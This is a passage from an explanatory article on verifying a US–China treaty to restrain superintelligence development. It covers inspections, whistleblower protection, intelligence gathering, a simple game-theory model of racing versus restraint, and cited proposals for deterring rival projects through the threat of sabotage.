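Until such chips exist, human inspectors would have to do most of the checking. Nuclear inspections show that governments will accept this in some circumstances. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world, and American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories in each other's countries. Scher and Thiergart rate jointly monitored gates at data centres as highly feasible within two years. Inspectors at the gates would catch chips leaving a declared site, but they couldn't monitor a site they didn't know existed.

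### Informants and spies

Only a few thousand people do the technical work at the leading AI companies, and perhaps a few hundred are essential to it. A secret project that recruited them would leave gaps elsewhere, and one of them might reveal it. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers from punishment and having member countries offer asylum to them and their families.

Governments could set up such a programme now, but it would work less well in China, where a researcher would risk prison and might distrust Washington more than Beijing. It could also miss a small, carefully chosen team. Interviews and tip-offs might reveal commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty, and China would regard paying informants as recruiting spies.

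Both governments would use their spies to check compliance with the treaty anyway. The draft allows this, and accepts hacking as a means of verification if it follows international law. Each side would promise not to interfere with such monitoring. After Volt Typhoon, Washington would struggle to distinguish a Chinese hacker checking on a training run from one preparing to shut off the power. Intelligence agencies also have a reason to keep quiet about what they find, since a detailed accusation can reveal how they got the information.

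### When restraint pays

Better checks make it less risky to trust a rival, and a simple game shows by how much. Each country chooses to restrain its laboratories or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented, and higher ones are better.

| A country's payoff | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

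Suppose a country thinks the other will show restraint with probability *p*. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3. Both countries would like joint restraint best, but a government that gave its rival only an even chance of keeping its word would still race.

Now suppose the restrained country has a 0.5 probability of noticing in time that the other is racing, so that it can race too and get 2. Restraint against a racer is then worth 1 on average instead of 0. Overall, restraint is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is better than racing if *p* is above 1/2. This calculation includes only the benefit of detection to the restrained country. If detection also cut the racing country's payoff from 3 to 2, the threshold would fall to 2/5.

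A country might gain more by racing alone than by joint restraint, contrary to what the payoffs so far assume, because the first to build a far more capable AI might be able to dominate the other. If the payoff from racing alone rises to 5 and nobody can detect cheating, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to one.

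Trust is no longer enough, because a country that is certain its rival will show restraint can gain by cheating. Let *q* be the probability that the rival detects the cheating and cuts the cheater's payoff from 5 to 2. The expected payoff from cheating is then 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 5 − 3*q*. This is less than the payoff of 4 from joint restraint only if *q* is above 1/3.

Inspectors may be able to achieve a one-in-three chance of finding a hidden project. If they had a 10 percent chance of finding it each month, they would have a 34 percent chance of finding it within four months. But they would have to find it before the cheater gained a decisive lead, and the cheater would have to expect a real penalty.

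### The numbers each side would dispute

Beijing would object to valuing joint restraint at 4, because it would be agreeing to stay in second place. If joint restraint were worth only 2.5 to China and racing alone were worth 3, China would keep to the agreement only if the chance of being caught were above 1/2. If joint restraint were worth less than 2, the value of an open race, China would prefer the race, and inspections could not change that. Giving China access to chips in exchange for limits could make restraint worth more to it.

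China would also doubt that it could get back to 2 after catching the Americans cheating. The United States has far more computing power, so China might discover a secret American project in time and still be unable to catch up.

Washington would dispute the odds of catching China cheating. McGuire thinks nobody could verify an agreement, and Chinese spying makes it harder for Americans to believe that *p*, the probability of catching a cheat, is high, even though Beijing seems to have partly kept its 2015 promise on commercial hacking. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" also implies a much larger gain from racing alone. If that gain were 10, *p* would have to be above 3/4. Someone who expects the United States to win an open race would also value it at more than 2.

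MIRI's researchers would assign lower payoffs to racing. If superintelligence killed everyone, including its makers, a country would gain nothing by racing to build it first, whatever its rival did. How good the checks need to be therefore depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain both countries without a treaty. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this account, a state would feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival kept control of the system, and would therefore disable the project before it succeeded. If both countries expected this, neither would gain much by starting.

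*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or the chip supply chain. It cites as precedents American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. In the game above, a side caught cheating gets a payoff of 2. If sabotage cut that to 0, joint restraint would hold if the probability of detection were above 1/5, instead of 1/3.

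Data centres depend on power and water networks, so hidden access to those networks would be useful for sabotaging them. Relying on sabotage to enforce a limit would therefore give China a reason to keep the kind of access Volt Typhoon has, which Washington wants to remove.

The most serious objection is that an attack could escalate. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and the United States both have them. A cyberattack that wrecked a data centre might also disrupt a nearby hospital, and the victim could retaliate against something other than AI. If each government thought the other would be too frightened to act, the threat of attack would deter neither.

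The threat of sabotage also depends on each country knowing what the other is doing. Barnett and Scher say a stable standoff requires each country to see enough of its rival's projects and be able to sabotage them. Without inspectors, a government might miss a project whose main advance was a better algorithm, or attack a data centre that was only serving customers. Without an agreed limit, neither country would know how far it could go before the other attacked. The MIRI draft sets such a limit and requires a country that takes action to state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop.

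AI projects will probably become harder to sabotage. Amodei wants American companies to protect their model weights better, and some of those protections would also keep out saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.
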